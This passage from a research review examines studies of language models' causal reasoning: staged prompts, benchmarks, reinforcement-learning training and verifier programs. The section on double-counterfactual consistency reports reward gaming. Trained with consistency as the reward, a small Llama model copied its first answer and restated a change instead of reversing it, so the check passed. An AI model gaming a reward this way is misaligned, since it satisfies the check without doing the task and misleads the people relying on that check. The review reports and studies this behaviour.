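### Four prompts instead of one

Another approach is to lead the model through the algorithm without changing the model itself. *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation* (Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues, 2024) splits the procedure into eight subquestions, each with worked examples, and passes little more than the answer from one to the next. With this method, PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, reached an F1 of 64, compared with 30 when it was given ordinary worked examples. The method required 16 calls to the model for each original question.

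Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025), in *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, tried a similar method on reasoning models from early 2025. They used a separate prompt for each of four steps: finding the lines, finding the colliders, adding the remaining arrows and judging the claim. A small program checked the format of each output and passed it on. For comparison, they also gave the models a single prompt that described all four steps.

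| Model | F1, one prompt | F1, four prompts | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 66.28 | 83.83 | 4,000, rising to 11,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 64.57 | 79.83 | 8,000, rising to 25,000 |

Even with one prompt, both models scored more than twice as high as GPT-4 had in 2023. With four prompts, o3-mini's error rate fell from 9.9 to 4.7 percent. The single prompt already described the algorithm, so the improvement must have come from dividing the work or from the extra computation.

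The study can't separate these two explanations because the four prompts used about three times as many tokens as the single prompt. A fairer comparison would be to give o3-mini the single prompt three times and take the majority answer, which would use roughly as many tokens as the four prompts.

The separate stages do show where the models went wrong. The F1 scores at each stage were:

| Model | Lines | Colliders | Other arrows | Claim |
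|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.58 |

The two stronger models read the list of correlations almost perfectly but lost most of their accuracy at the end, when they had to decide whether a claim held in every remaining graph. Sgouritsa and colleagues describe one such error, in which the model found the right graph but then mistook an undirected line for an arrow. Someone who made this mistake in the second example above would accept "A causes C" because one of the three graphs contains that arrow.

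### Does rechecking correct mistakes?

To find out why reasoning helps, Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar compared Llama 3.3 70B with DeepSeek-R1-70B, a version of the same model that learned to reason by training on DeepSeek-R1's output. They chose about 100 questions on which Llama drew at least one line wrongly. The reasoning version got all of them right.

One statement of independence is enough to erase the line between a pair, but Llama often seemed to need several. The pairs it classified correctly had an average of 4.1 such statements, and the pairs it got wrong had 2.9. It seems to have treated the statements as cumulative evidence instead of applying a rule. The reasoning version went through the pairs one at a time and often returned to them, taking an average of 66 small steps.

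Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar conclude that this rechecking is a key mechanism for correcting errors, because it was associated with the pairs that Llama had got wrong. But the difficulty of a pair is a likely confounder. Llama would make more mistakes on hard pairs, and the reasoning version would recheck them more often, even if rechecking did no good. The 100 questions also make the reasoning version look more accurate than it is, since it scored only 0.83 at this stage on the full test. Deleting the rechecks from its reasoning and letting it continue would be a better test of whether they correct errors.

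### Were the questions perturbed?

Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar did not test their method on renamed or reworded questions, even though they cite the collapse of the fine-tuned models on such questions as a reason for developing it. Their models were not fine-tuned on Corr2Cause, so a similar collapse is less likely. But the questions have been public since 2023 and may have been in a model's training data.

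In a related test, Sgouritsa and colleagues changed the letters and wording in their prompts but not the test questions. PaLM 2's score did not fall with new letters and fell only slightly with new wording, so the model was not just matching the questions to similar-looking examples. However, the test compared overall scores, and a model can keep the same score while getting different questions wrong. The method also gave correct answers to two stories with real variables, such as paracetamol and empathy, but that is too few to establish much.

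Jin and colleagues published their perturbed questions, so anyone could run the missing test. The most informative result would be how often a model answers a question correctly in all three versions (original, reworded and renamed).

### Writing down a graph first

Sun, Nogueira and Silva (2025), in *Structured Thinking Matters*, split the task into two stages. The model first writes the correlations as a graph in a fixed format, with labels such as "correlates with" on the lines. It then receives the graph and the question, and gives its answer. For Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model from 2025, this raised F1 from 32.71 to 48.26.

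Accuracy, however, stayed at 78 percent, below the 85 percent that a program would get by always answering "no". The reported percentages imply these counts:

| | Valid claims accepted (of 180) | Invalid claims accepted (of 982) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 61 | 132 |
| Graph first | 118 | 191 |

Sun and colleagues write that the method substantially reduced false positives, but the number of invalid claims the model accepted rose by 59. The model still got better at distinguishing valid claims from invalid ones. It accepted 66 percent of valid claims and 19 percent of invalid ones, compared with 34 and 13 percent before, so it also became more likely to accept claims of either kind.

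The gain may have been limited because the graph contains lines but no arrows. The model still has to find the colliders, add the other arrows and judge the claim without help, and judging the claim was the hardest step even for o3-mini. Sun and colleagues report that the method held up when they changed names and wording, but they give no scores for this. Qwen3 improved even when the prompt included the original question, whereas GPT-4o lost the benefit of an extracted graph once the prompt included a reversed story again.

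### A low score from a 2026 model

A more recent result is less encouraging. *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (Roy and Parbhoo, 2026) reports that GLM-5.1, a 2026 model, scored only 34.2 F1 on Corr2Cause when asked directly with its thinking mode on, about half of what o3-mini scored a year earlier with one prompt.

The prompts may explain much of the difference. o3-mini's prompt described the PC algorithm and told the model to use it. Qwen3-32B, which Sun and colleagues asked directly, scored 32.7, close to GLM-5.1's score. GLM-5.1 was also only 37.5 percent accurate, so it must have accepted most of the invalid claims. A model might do this if it judged whether a claim was compatible with the correlations instead of whether it followed from them. Giving GLM-5.1 o3-mini's prompt would show whether this was the problem.

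The study itself also warrants caution. Roy and Parbhoo argue that prompting and fine-tuning are bound to fail because they can't reliably separate graphs whose descriptions are nearly identical. Their main example is a chain and a fork, which they say require opposite answers. But a chain and a fork on the same three variables produce the same correlations, so under the benchmark's rule they always have the same answer, and a model doesn't need to separate them. The mathematical argument assumes that a model's measure of similarity between texts stays essentially fixed. It is unclear how far this applies to staged prompts, where the model judges the claim from a graph it has already worked out, not from the original list.

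The extended version of the benchmark, with 7 to 24 variables, doesn't settle the question either. The correct answer is always "no", so a model could score well by habitually rejecting claims, without reasoning carefully.

### Longer causal paths

If a model makes a small error at each step, its answers should get worse as the path from cause to effect gets longer. *Compositional Causal Reasoning Evaluation in Language Models* (Maasch, Hüyük and colleagues, 2025) tests this with a puzzle about a party. Xinyu is happy if she gets at least seven candies, and every other guest is happy if they get enough candies or if certain other guests are happy. Xinyu's happiness can therefore affect Yasmin's only through Celine and then Daphne.

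The researchers wanted to know how often Xinyu makes the difference, meaning that Yasmin would be happy if Xinyu were and unhappy if she weren't. This is called the probability of necessity and sufficiency. Because every path runs through Celine, it equals the product of two shorter effects. With made-up numbers:

Xinyu makes the difference to Celine: 0.6

Celine makes the difference to Yasmin: 0.5

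Xinyu makes the difference to Yasmin: 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3

The models only answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether Celine would be happy if Xinyu were happy regardless of the candies, and the researchers calculated these probabilities from the answers. They could then compare each estimate with the true value, and compare the estimate for the whole path with the product of the estimates for its parts.

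Of the seven models, only OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024, was right about the whole path. None of the other models estimated Xinyu's effect on Yasmin to within 10 percent of the truth, with or without worked examples of reasoning. With such examples, GPT-4o's estimates of the shorter effects were usually right, and so were their products, but it still got the whole path wrong. Some of its answers left out one of a guest's causes, and others stopped partway along the path.

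For every model except o1, errors were larger when more guests stood between cause and effect. A GPT-4o user could have avoided this problem by asking about each short stretch of the path separately and multiplying the results, which is another form of staged prompting. But Maasch and colleagues used a single eight-guest puzzle to show that their method works, not to rank models. Since o1 solved it, we can't tell from this puzzle how long a path would have to be for o1 to fail too.

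### Open-ended what-if questions

Unlike Corr2Cause and the party puzzle, a question such as "What if smartphones had never been widely adopted?" has no right answer and no procedure for finding one. *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) introduces WhatIfBench, a benchmark of 220 questions of this kind collected from sources including the xkcd *What If* site and alternate-history forums.

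GPT-5.4 gives each answer two scores. For the process score, it first breaks the answer into claims and the causal links between them, then checks whether the answer states each link explicitly. The score is the share of links that pass. For the rubric score, it grades the answer on criteria written for that question, such as whether it keeps to the premise and covers the main mechanisms. The final score is the average of the two. The table shows the average for each type of question, out of 100:

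| Model | Science and technology | History and society | Mixed | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 68.4 | 59.7 | 65.1 | 64.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 62.6 | 54.9 | 57.3 | 59.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 61.1 | 51.4 | 51.0 | 56.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.1 | 51.1 | 46.9 | 55.1 |
| Qwen3-Max | 56.6 | 46.3 | 52.1 | 52.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 55.0 | 48.3 | 51.4 | 52.0 |

The ranking seems reliable. It stayed the same when Claude Sonnet 5 did the grading, and GPT-5.4's final scores correlated with people's scores at 0.83, compared with 0.94 between people.

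A score of 65 is harder to interpret, because the process score measures whether an answer states its causal links, not whether they are true. A false account of a world without smartphones could score well if it were clear, while a sound account would lose points for leaving an obvious step to the reader. People who checked samples of the extracted links considered about 90 percent valid, but GPT-5.4 passed only 54 to 66 percent. Many of the failures may therefore be links that a reader would have understood anyway.

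Wang and colleagues also sorted the weak answers (those with a final score below 60) by what had gone wrong. The most common problem for every model was a causal gap, where an answer jumps from a cause to a distant effect without a clear link. An answer might go straight from the absence of smartphones to the survival of local newspapers without mentioning advertising. Gaps appeared in 49 percent of GPT-5.5's weak answers and in 60 to 70 percent of the other models'. These rates are partly a result of the scoring, since missing links lower the process score, which makes an answer more likely to count as weak.

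Premise drift is more clearly an error of reasoning. It occurs when an answer goes back to real-world assumptions that the premise rules out, for instance that people without smartphones would still order taxis through an app. Wang and colleagues found it in 14.5 percent of GPT-5.5's weak answers and in 30 to 39 percent of the other models' weak answers.

The same six models scored between 77 and 86 percent on CounterBench, a set of formal counterfactuals. Clarke and colleagues' one-word prompt had produced scores close to 50 percent on the same set. GPT-5.5 scored 84 percent, compared with 50 percent in their test. This strongly suggests that the prompt or the answer format caused the earlier failure, rather than an inability to reason about counterfactuals.

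Step-by-step prompts helped GPT-5.5 only a little on WhatIfBench. CausalCoT, a prompt that leads a model through a series of causal subquestions, raised its final score from 64.6 to 67.3. The rubric score rose by five points, but the process score hardly changed. The answers covered more of what the graders were looking for but did not state a larger share of the graders' links. Asking for longer answers did not help either, since GPT-5.5 scored 65.2 when asked for a long answer and 65.6 when asked for a short one. However, those instructions may not have changed how much the model reasoned before answering.

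CausalCoT had a much larger effect on the differences between subjects. GPT-5.5's score on history and society rose from 59.7 to 68.1, while its score on science and technology fell from 68.4 to 66.2. Wang and colleagues conclude from results with the standard prompt that historical and social questions are generally harder for models, but CausalCoT reversed the order for GPT-5.5.

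## Can training make causal reasoning robust?

Step-by-step prompts don't change the model itself, so someone has to supply them every time. Training could teach a model to follow the procedure without being prompted. But the early models that Jin and colleagues fine-tuned on Corr2Cause did much worse when the variables were given different letters, so a trained model also has to be tested on questions unlike those in its training data.

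### What does training reward?

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on questions with worked solutions, making it more likely to write each next word of those solutions. In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, the model writes its own attempts, so people don't have to write out the reasoning. A program compares each final answer with a key but doesn't check the reasoning, and training then makes the attempts with correct answers more likely.

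Suppose a model is asked what share of the patients in the earlier example would recover if everyone had the treatment. Fine-tuning would train the model to imitate a solution that adjusts for age, including its wording. Reinforcement learning would reward any attempt that ended in 0.55. A model that used the raw recovery rate would answer 0.70 and get no reward, which would discourage rung collapse. But if a coin flip had decided who got the treatment, the raw rate would be correct, and training would reward a model that never checked for confounders.

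Chang and Geng (2026), in *Epistemic Regret Minimization*, call this second outcome reward entrenchment. They also prove that if a hidden confounder drives both X and Y, a reward that depends only on the observed values of X and Y can't rule out an effect of X on Y. The proof doesn't cover rewards based on an answer key that a program computes from a known causal graph. Those rewards favour causal reasoning, but only on questions where observing a variable and intervening on it give different answers. Many questions don't meet this condition unless the designers ensure that they do, as Dai and colleagues found with their own generator.

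Rewarding correct answers may also do little to make a model's answers depend on its written reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reports that on 19 of 40 general reasoning tasks, the written reasoning had less effect on the answer after reinforcement learning than before.

### Five ways to train on the same questions

*Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* compares five training methods on a dataset called CauGym. A program draws a random causal graph with up to ten variables, gives each variable a rule, and writes a question about one of seven quantities, including average effects, effects through a mediator, and the probability that a cause was necessary for an outcome. Some variables have familiar names, and others have random four-letter strings as names.

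The answer is a number to four decimal places, usually with a yes or no, so it is much harder to guess than an answer on CLadder. One question asks whether low market demand makes low stress more likely, with other causes held fixed and talent as a confounder. The calculation is:

Low talent: 0.7671 − 0.8770 = −0.1099

High talent: 0.7114 − 0.8610 = −0.1496

Weighted average: −0.1099 × 0.6188 − 0.1496 × 0.3812 = −0.1250

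A model that only compared the first two probabilities would get the "no" right and the number wrong.

The researchers started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an open model from early 2025, and briefly fine-tuned it. They then trained five versions of the result. One had more fine-tuning on 3,500 worked solutions, two learned from stored examples of good and bad solutions (DPO and KTO), and two used reinforcement learning on 3,500 questions (PPO and GRPO). The table shows accuracy on CaLM, an older benchmark. The researchers copied its method of generating questions for CauGym.

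| Model | Accuracy (percent) |
|---|---|
| Original 14B model | 27.2 |
| After the first round | 51.0 |
| DPO | 52.4 |
| KTO | 57.4 |
| More fine-tuning | 70.2 |
| PPO | 92.1 |
| GRPO | 93.5 |
| OpenAI o3, no extra training | 55.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1, no extra training | 57.0 |

The comparison with larger models probably overstates the trained model's advantage. Qwen3-235B scored 6 percent overall and 0.4 percent on calculating average effects, some of which take a single subtraction. These low scores more likely reflect a problem with the answer format or length than an inability to subtract.

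The answer key is also questionable for one of the seven quantities, the effect of a treatment on those who received it. In the researchers' illustration, "appearance" is high in 43.58 percent of cases with low traffic congestion and 5.11 percent of cases with high congestion. The question is whether high appearance would have been more likely in the low-congestion cases if congestion had been high. It would have been far less likely, so the key's "yes" is wrong in plain English, although its figure of 0.3847 fits the formal definition of the quantity. When DeepSeek-R1 reworded this question for another test, it replaced "more likely" with "reduced", which makes "yes" correct.

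On questions about this quantity, o3 scored 30 percent and the GRPO model scored 90 percent. If the other questions about it share the flaw, a model could lose marks for reading them correctly, and training partly taught the GRPO model the answer key's convention. That can't explain the whole improvement, because the GRPO model scored at least 87 percent on each of the other six quantities.

### Which mistakes does training remove?

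The researchers sorted the wrong answers by where each solution failed. Averaged over the seven quantities, the mistakes on CaLM, as a percentage of all questions, were:

| Mistake | After the first round | More fine-tuning | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising the task | 2.1 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| Choosing what to adjust for | 17.1 | 19.1 | 3.3 |
| Finding the formula | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Putting in the numbers | 0.9 | 3.6 | 2.7 |
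| Arithmetic | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| "Unexpected", such as repetition | 27.1 | 3.4 | 0.0 |

Fine-tuning mostly stopped the model from rambling and did little for the central causal step, choosing what to adjust for. GRPO removed more than four-fifths of the errors in that step. After GRPO, the model put in the wrong numbers much more often than it misjudged the task, by the researchers' own count, although they describe its remaining failures as mainly about recognising the task and choosing the adjustment. Most of the errors with numbers came from questions about whether a cause was necessary or sufficient.

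The five CauGym test sets change the questions in different ways. One rewords them. Another rewords them and also omits the instruction that names the quantity to calculate. A third contains only questions that require backdoor adjustment. The last two add two true but useless facts, or remove two necessary ones. The accuracy in percent was:

| Test | After the first round | More fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning (average of PPO and GRPO) |
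|---|---|---|---|
| CaLM | 51 | 70 | 93 |
| Reworded | 47 | 62 | 86 |
| Instruction omitted | 34 | 40 | 90 |
| Adjustment required | 39 | 54 | 84 |
| Redundant facts added | 50 | 66 | 90 |
| Necessary facts removed | 52 | 54 | 82 |

The fine-tuned model lost 31 points without the instruction, so it had relied heavily on being told which quantity to calculate. The models trained by reinforcement learning lost only 3 points.

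However, their robustness depended on details of the training. With the instruction omitted, the standard GRPO model scored about 91 percent, a version trained only on questions with meaningful variable names scored 53 percent, and a version not rewarded for setting out its reasoning in the required format scored 65 percent. The researchers call the decline in the last version marginal, which is true of the other tests but not of this one.

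A high score on the test with necessary facts removed doesn't show that a model can recognize missing information. The prompt told the models to write a set phrase if information was missing, and every question was missing information, so a model that always wrote the phrase would have scored 100 percent. Mixing in complete questions would show whether the models could distinguish them from incomplete ones.

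### Does the improvement carry over to other benchmarks?

All these test questions come from the same source as the training questions. This is a serious limitation, because a high score could reflect either reasoning or learned patterns. The random forest that did so well on CLadder had also trained on questions from the same generator. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, Gui and Ji (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a very small language model, on worked solutions to 90 percent of CLadder, and it then scored 95 percent on held-out questions with familiar variables.

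Rewording the questions doesn't settle the matter, because the numbers and the underlying calculations stay the same. The questions that require adjustment are a better test, since they rule out simply comparing two probabilities, but a model could still have learned a routine that works only for this generator. The best evidence comes from benchmarks that other teams built. These are the scores before any of the training and after GRPO:

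| Benchmark | Before | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| CaLM (same method of generation) | 27.2 | 93.5 |
| CLadder (another generator, similar calculations) | 57.7 | 71.9 |
| CLEAR (understanding causal graphs) | 43.3 | 47.2 |
| CausalProbe, easy set (news stories) | 80.3 | 80.5 |

The improvement shrinks from 66 points to almost nothing as the questions become less like the training data. The 14-point gain on CLadder is the best sign of a transferable skill, because the training used no CLadder questions. But a model can answer many CLadder questions correctly by comparing the first two probabilities, and some of the gain may come from the model no longer rambling. The training seems to have taught a real but narrow skill, and there is no sign that it helps with ordinary stories about causes.

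### Training on one rung and testing on another

Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, trained Qwen2.5 models separately on each rung of the ladder of causation. Each question supplies a graph of ten yes-or-no variables and every probability needed, and the model must calculate a probability to within 0.01. The researchers excluded test questions on which the observation or intervention made no measurable difference to the answer. The scores for models trained and tested on the same rung, in percent, were:

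| Rung | Size | Before training | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Association | 7B | 18.6 | 40.4 | 57.4 |
| Association | 32B | 58.7 | 48.0 | 78.0 |
| Intervention | 7B | 51.0 | 58.2 | 90.4 |
| Intervention | 32B | 89.4 | 69.8 | 97.4 |
| Counterfactual | 7B | 7.3 | 15.3 | 13.6 |
| Counterfactual | 32B | 11.0 | 18.1 | 16.4 |

Association is harder than intervention here because the question supplies the whole causal model. An intervention only sets a variable's value, while an observation also requires reasoning backwards to its likely causes.

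The fine-tuned models had to answer without written reasoning, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. On association and intervention, the 32B model did better before any training, when it could reason in writing, than after fine-tuning.

Training on either of the lower two rungs, association and intervention, helped with the other. The 32B model scored 97.5 percent on intervention after reinforcement learning on association alone, and 74.1 percent on association after training on intervention alone. The transfer was weaker in the 7B model, which scored 39.7 percent on association after training on intervention and 57.4 percent after training on association.

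Every model failed on counterfactual questions. In the solutions Lu and colleagues read, no model tried to infer the unobserved state of the case, before or after training, and explaining the procedure in the prompt barely helped. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen attempts that sometimes succeed, and the models made few of these.

The smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, rarely succeeded at step-by-step calculation, and training instead taught it to stop trying. In one sample of 80 answers, the share with no worked calculation rose from 36 to 80 percent.

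These scores depend heavily on which questions are excluded. The trained 32B model scored 73 percent on the full counterfactual test of 8,000 questions, but only 16 percent on the 712 questions that passed the filter. Anyone who saw only the full-test score would think the model could handle counterfactuals.

CauGym also includes counterfactual questions, and its GRPO model answered about 90 percent of them correctly. The difference is probably that a model can learn to answer CauGym's questions by applying a formula directly to the probabilities supplied, without learning to infer a hidden state.

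### Replacing the names with letters

Gui and Ji's method, causality-aware post-training, tries to stop a model from associating particular events with particular answers. GPT-4o-mini first finds the events in a question and replaces them with random capital letters. "The husband sets the alarm" might become "K = 1". The model trains on these versions, and test questions go through the same replacement. The table shows Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on CLadder, in percent, when it trained on worked solutions:

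| Training questions | Names | Familiar stories | Contrary to common sense | Nonsense words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | kept | 68.0 | 68.9 | 62.7 |
| 100 | replaced | 76.0 | 78.0 | 69.4 |
| 200 | kept | 68.7 | 68.9 | 66.1 |
| 200 | replaced | 79.0 | 79.9 | 73.7 |
| 90 percent of CLadder | kept | 95.4 | 95.7 | 88.1 |
| 90 percent of CLadder | replaced | 93.1 | 94.6 | 88.6 |

With 100 or 200 training questions, replacing the names raised accuracy by 7 to 11 points. The advantage disappeared when training used most of the benchmark. Familiar names were not the main problem on CLadder, where models did about as well on stories that contradict common sense as on ordinary ones.

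The method helped more on PrOntoQA, a test of logical deduction where names do mislead models. After training on 90 percent of the data with the names kept, the model scored 100 percent on familiar statements and 74 percent on ones that contradict common sense. Replacing the names raised the score on statements that contradict common sense to 93 percent.

Replacing variable names with letters removes only one kind of shortcut. A model can still compare the first two probabilities in a question, whatever the variables are called. The replacement step also seems imperfect. All three kinds of CLadder question should look much the same once the names are gone, yet the model still did worse on those that originally used nonsense words.

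A model can do without variable names in CLadder because the benchmark supplies the causal graph. Outside a benchmark, the names may be essential. A user who presents a table of recovery rates usually doesn't supply a graph, so replacing "age" with "K" would remove the information the model needs to decide whether to adjust for it.

### Criticising the reasoning

Chang and Geng propose judging a model's reasoning instead of its answer. A second model reads the first model's written reasoning and looks for causal mistakes, such as an unexamined confounder or a backdoor path left open. They eventually want to use this criticism as a training reward, but so far they have only tried it on already trained models and in a simulation.

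They used the 1,360 CausalT5K cases that measure rung collapse and gave each model feedback on the ones it had got wrong. With feedback on the outcome alone, GPT-4 Turbo corrected 31 percent of its errors and GPT-5.2 corrected 25 percent. With criticism of their reasoning, they corrected 91 and 78 percent, respectively. Weaker models such as GPT-3.5 corrected about 90 percent of their errors with either kind of feedback.

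These gains are large, but the right answer to every case in this set is "no". Telling a model that it has overlooked a confounder pushes it towards "no", and the researchers used the answer key to select cases where it had wrongly said "yes". To show that criticism improves judgement, they would also need to apply it to sound claims and check that the model still accepted them. There is some reason for concern, because Chang and Geng report that criticism in an authoritative tone did more harm than good to GPT-3.5 and Gemini.

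The prompt may matter as much as the criticism. When Chang and Geng reran Llama 3.3 70B on 1,101 cases with updated prompts, its rate of rung collapse fell from 15.1 to 3.8 percent.

### Changing a fact and changing it back

Criticism of this kind requires a judge that can recognise causal mistakes. In *Better Think Thrice*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose a simpler check, called double counterfactual consistency, that also works without an answer key. The model answers a question, changes one of the facts and answers again, then reverses the change and answers a third time. It passes if the first and third answers match.

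In one of their examples, a shop sells 40 televisions. A quarter are smart TVs, an eighth are analogue and the rest are OLED. Phi-4, a small open model, worked out the number of OLED sets as follows:

Original question: 40 − 10 − 5 = 25

A promotion sells five more smart TVs, with the same total: 40 − 15 − 5 = 20

The promotion is cancelled: 40 − 10 − 5 = 25

Phi-4 failed the check on a similar question about toys. It correctly found that a tube contained 14 balls, then raised the total number of toys from 62 to 70 and got 22. To reverse the change, it put the total back to 62 but also reduced the number of stuffed animals from 8 to 6, which gave 16 instead of 14. The check would have rejected a correct answer because of this mistake in the reversal.

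Lin and colleagues tested six small open models on mathematics and short computer programs, not on causal graphs. On GSM8K, a well-known set of school maths problems, most models were accurate more often than they were consistent. The researchers suspect that the models had memorised many of the answers, which is plausible, but mistakes like the one about the toys would produce the same gap.

The check can also serve as a filter, with the model retrying until its first and third answers agree. This took about four attempts on average. Filtering improved accuracy on GSM8K questions with an added condition or irrelevant information, although the Qwen models got the full benefit only when the prompt had no worked examples. On altered programming questions, filtering helped the Llama models and hurt the others. On the altered maths questions, reinforcement learning with consistency as a reward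 did slightly better than filtering. On the original GSM8K questions, neither approach improved much on worked examples alone.

The check can't detect a mistake that the model makes both times. In the patient example, a model that compared raw recovery rates would wrongly conclude that the treatment helps. It would reach the same conclusion after changing the number of recoveries and changing it back, because the raw rates would be the same. The check also doesn't test the middle answer, so a model that ignored the promotion and answered 25 all three times would pass.

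Using the check as a reward also gives the model a reason to copy its first answer. Lin and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B for longer than usual to see what would happen. In one question, Randolph is 5 years older than Sydney and will reveal his age only if he is at least 63 years older than her; otherwise, the answer should be 0. The model answered 55, his actual age. It then changed the question so that Randolph would otherwise reveal a random number, and answered that his age could not be determined. In the third step, it restated this change instead of reversing it, reasoned that Randolph would reveal a random number, and answered 55 anyway.

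Lin and colleagues recommend stopping training early. They also suggest separating the three steps so that the model can't see its first answer when it gives the third. That would prevent copying, but a model that misread the question the same way each time would still pass.

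## Can outside checks and experiments catch a model's causal errors?

Majority voting can't catch a mistake that a model keeps repeating, and on causal questions it can fail even when most of the answers are right.

Suppose that age affects both treatment and recovery, sex affects only recovery, and the treatment works partly by lowering blood pressure. We ask a model ten times for a set of variables to adjust for:

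| Answer | Times given | Valid? |
|---|---|---|
| Age and blood pressure | 4 | No, because blood pressure is a mediator |
| Age | 3 | Yes |
| Age and sex | 3 | Yes |

The invalid set wins with four votes, although six of the ten answers were valid. If the model gives these answers 40, 30 and 30 percent of the time in the long run, the invalid set is even more likely to win with 1,000 answers than with ten. A program that could check whether a set is valid would need only one valid answer among the ten, and the chance of getting at least one is 1 − 0.4¹⁰, or 99.99 percent.

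### How CALVER chooses an answer

Vaidya, Jerzak and colleagues (2026), in *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails*, built such a program, called CALVER. It works as follows:

1. The model answers the same question several times, usually eight. Each time it fills in six fields: the causal graph, the question, its strategy (such as a set to adjust for), the rule it used, the result and the final answer.
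2. The program checks each field and gives a point for each one that passes. To check an adjustment set, it deletes the arrows that leave the treatment and tests whether the set d-separates treatment from outcome. It also rejects sets that contain anything the treatment affects.
3. If the question is whether an intervention on X can affect Y, the program deletes the arrows into X and looks for a path of arrows from X to Y.
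4. The program picks the answer with the most points, or the earliest of them if there is a tie.

In the example above, the set with blood pressure would lose points, and either valid set could score highest. When a question supplies probabilities, the program also recalculates the effect. For the original patient table, a solution that compared raw recovery rates would fail because it would leave the path through age open.

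The main test used 126 questions from CLEAR, a benchmark on causal graphs. Each question supplied the graph and asked the model for one of several valid answers. The models' answers appear to come from three versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024.

| Method of choosing among eight answers | Valid choices (percent) |
|---|---|
| CALVER without the causal check | 23.5 |
| Always the first answer | 24.8 |
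| Language model as judge | 27.4 |
| The model's own confidence | 30.1 |
| Reward model (trained to rate answers) | 30.5 |
| Majority vote | 30.9 |
| CALVER | 42.1 |
| Best possible choice | 51.8 |

CALVER did worse than voting when it checked only the format of the answers, so the improvement came from the causal check. With the larger Qwen2.5-14B, accuracy was 69 percent with CALVER and 46 percent with voting. On a harder set of questions, a judge with 72 billion parameters did no better than voting.

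The comparison favours CALVER, though, because the program and the grader apply the same rule to the same graph. It's more surprising that CALVER fell ten points short of the best possible choice. The format checks probably explain this, since a valid answer in a badly completed form can score lower than an invalid answer in a well-completed one. In one example from Vaidya and colleagues, a valid set earned one point and an invalid set earned four.

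An invalid answer won the most votes outright in 226 (39 percent) of the 576 groups of answers that contained at least one valid answer. CALVER chose a valid answer in 155 of those 226. It did slightly worse than voting in the other 350 groups, so its advantage came entirely from cases where an invalid answer would have won the vote.

Benchmarks that list only one correct answer can, like voting, cause valid answers to be rejected. In an audit of 21 valid answers that CALVER chose, 11 differed from the answer listed in CLEAR, so a grader that accepted only the listed answers would have marked those 11 wrong.

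CALVER made almost no difference on CLadder and Corr2Cause. Both have yes-or-no questions, so votes can't be split among several valid answers. Vaidya and colleagues had predicted this, but it means CALVER doesn't help with many of the questions on which researchers have found causal errors.

### What if the model has to draw the graph?

Given a correct graph, an ordinary program can find a valid adjustment set without a language model. CALVER would be more useful on text, where the model has to draw the graph first. The program would then check each answer against the graph the model drew for it, and the grader would use the true graph.

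Vaidya and colleagues tested this on published causal networks rewritten as prose, again with Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives percentages.

| Text | Graph exactly right | Majority vote | CALVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| States each causal link | 83 | 50.8 | 75.0 |
| Describes the mechanisms | 37 | 31.3 | 45.5 |
| Ordinary narrative with distractions | 34 | 33.3 | 50.9 |

CALVER still beat voting when about two-thirds of the graphs contained an error, because many errors are irrelevant to the question. If a model reversed an arrow between two variables unrelated to the treatment, the same adjustment sets would be valid. However, the researchers used a descriptive or narrative text only if an automatic procedure could recover the correct graph from it, so these texts were probably clearer than most. With a looser filter, CALVER's advantage on these kinds of text shrank by two or three points.

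A single missing arrow can also make a wrong answer pass every check. Suppose a model reads about the patients in the original table and leaves the arrow from age to recovery out of its graph. Nothing in that graph confounds treatment and recovery, so comparing the raw rates is valid under it. The program would recalculate the effect as 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20 and give full marks to an answer that recommends a harmful treatment.

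Vaidya and colleagues prove that a strict version of CALVER never approves a wrong answer about whether an average effect exceeds a threshold. This guarantee requires the graph and the probabilities to be correct. They also tested CALVER with deliberately damaged graphs. Its advantage over voting fell from 14.7 points to 11.5 when they reversed a tenth of the arrows, and to 6.6 with the worst damage.

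Comparing the graphs that the model draws for the same text does not reliably reveal its errors. In a second set of narratives, the model tended to misread a story in the same way each time. Its graphs for the same text typically shared over 90 percent of their arrows, though few were exactly right.

On the same set, the researchers tried a simpler method than CALVER, combining the model's graphs into one and having a program work out the answer from it. This method was right 93 percent of the time when the text stated the causal links and 97 percent when it described the mechanisms, compared with 84 and 82 percent for CALVER. On narratives, the two methods were about equally accurate.

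### Correct formulas that look wrong

A model may also express a correct answer differently from the answer key. In a randomised trial, P(recovery | do(treatment)) and P(recovery | treatment) are equal because no arrow enters treatment in the causal graph. A grader that compares only the text of the formulas would mark one wrong if the answer key used the other.

He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Correctness in LLM Causal Reasoning via Symbolic Verification*, wrote a program called DoVerifier to recognise such cases. It uses the three rules of do-calculus, which Pearl developed for rewriting formulas about interventions. Each rule applies only if a certain d-separation holds in the graph:

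- Drop or add an observation that carries no further information about the outcome.
- Replace an intervention with an observation, or the reverse, when both lead to the same probability.
- Drop or add an intervention that has no effect on the outcome.

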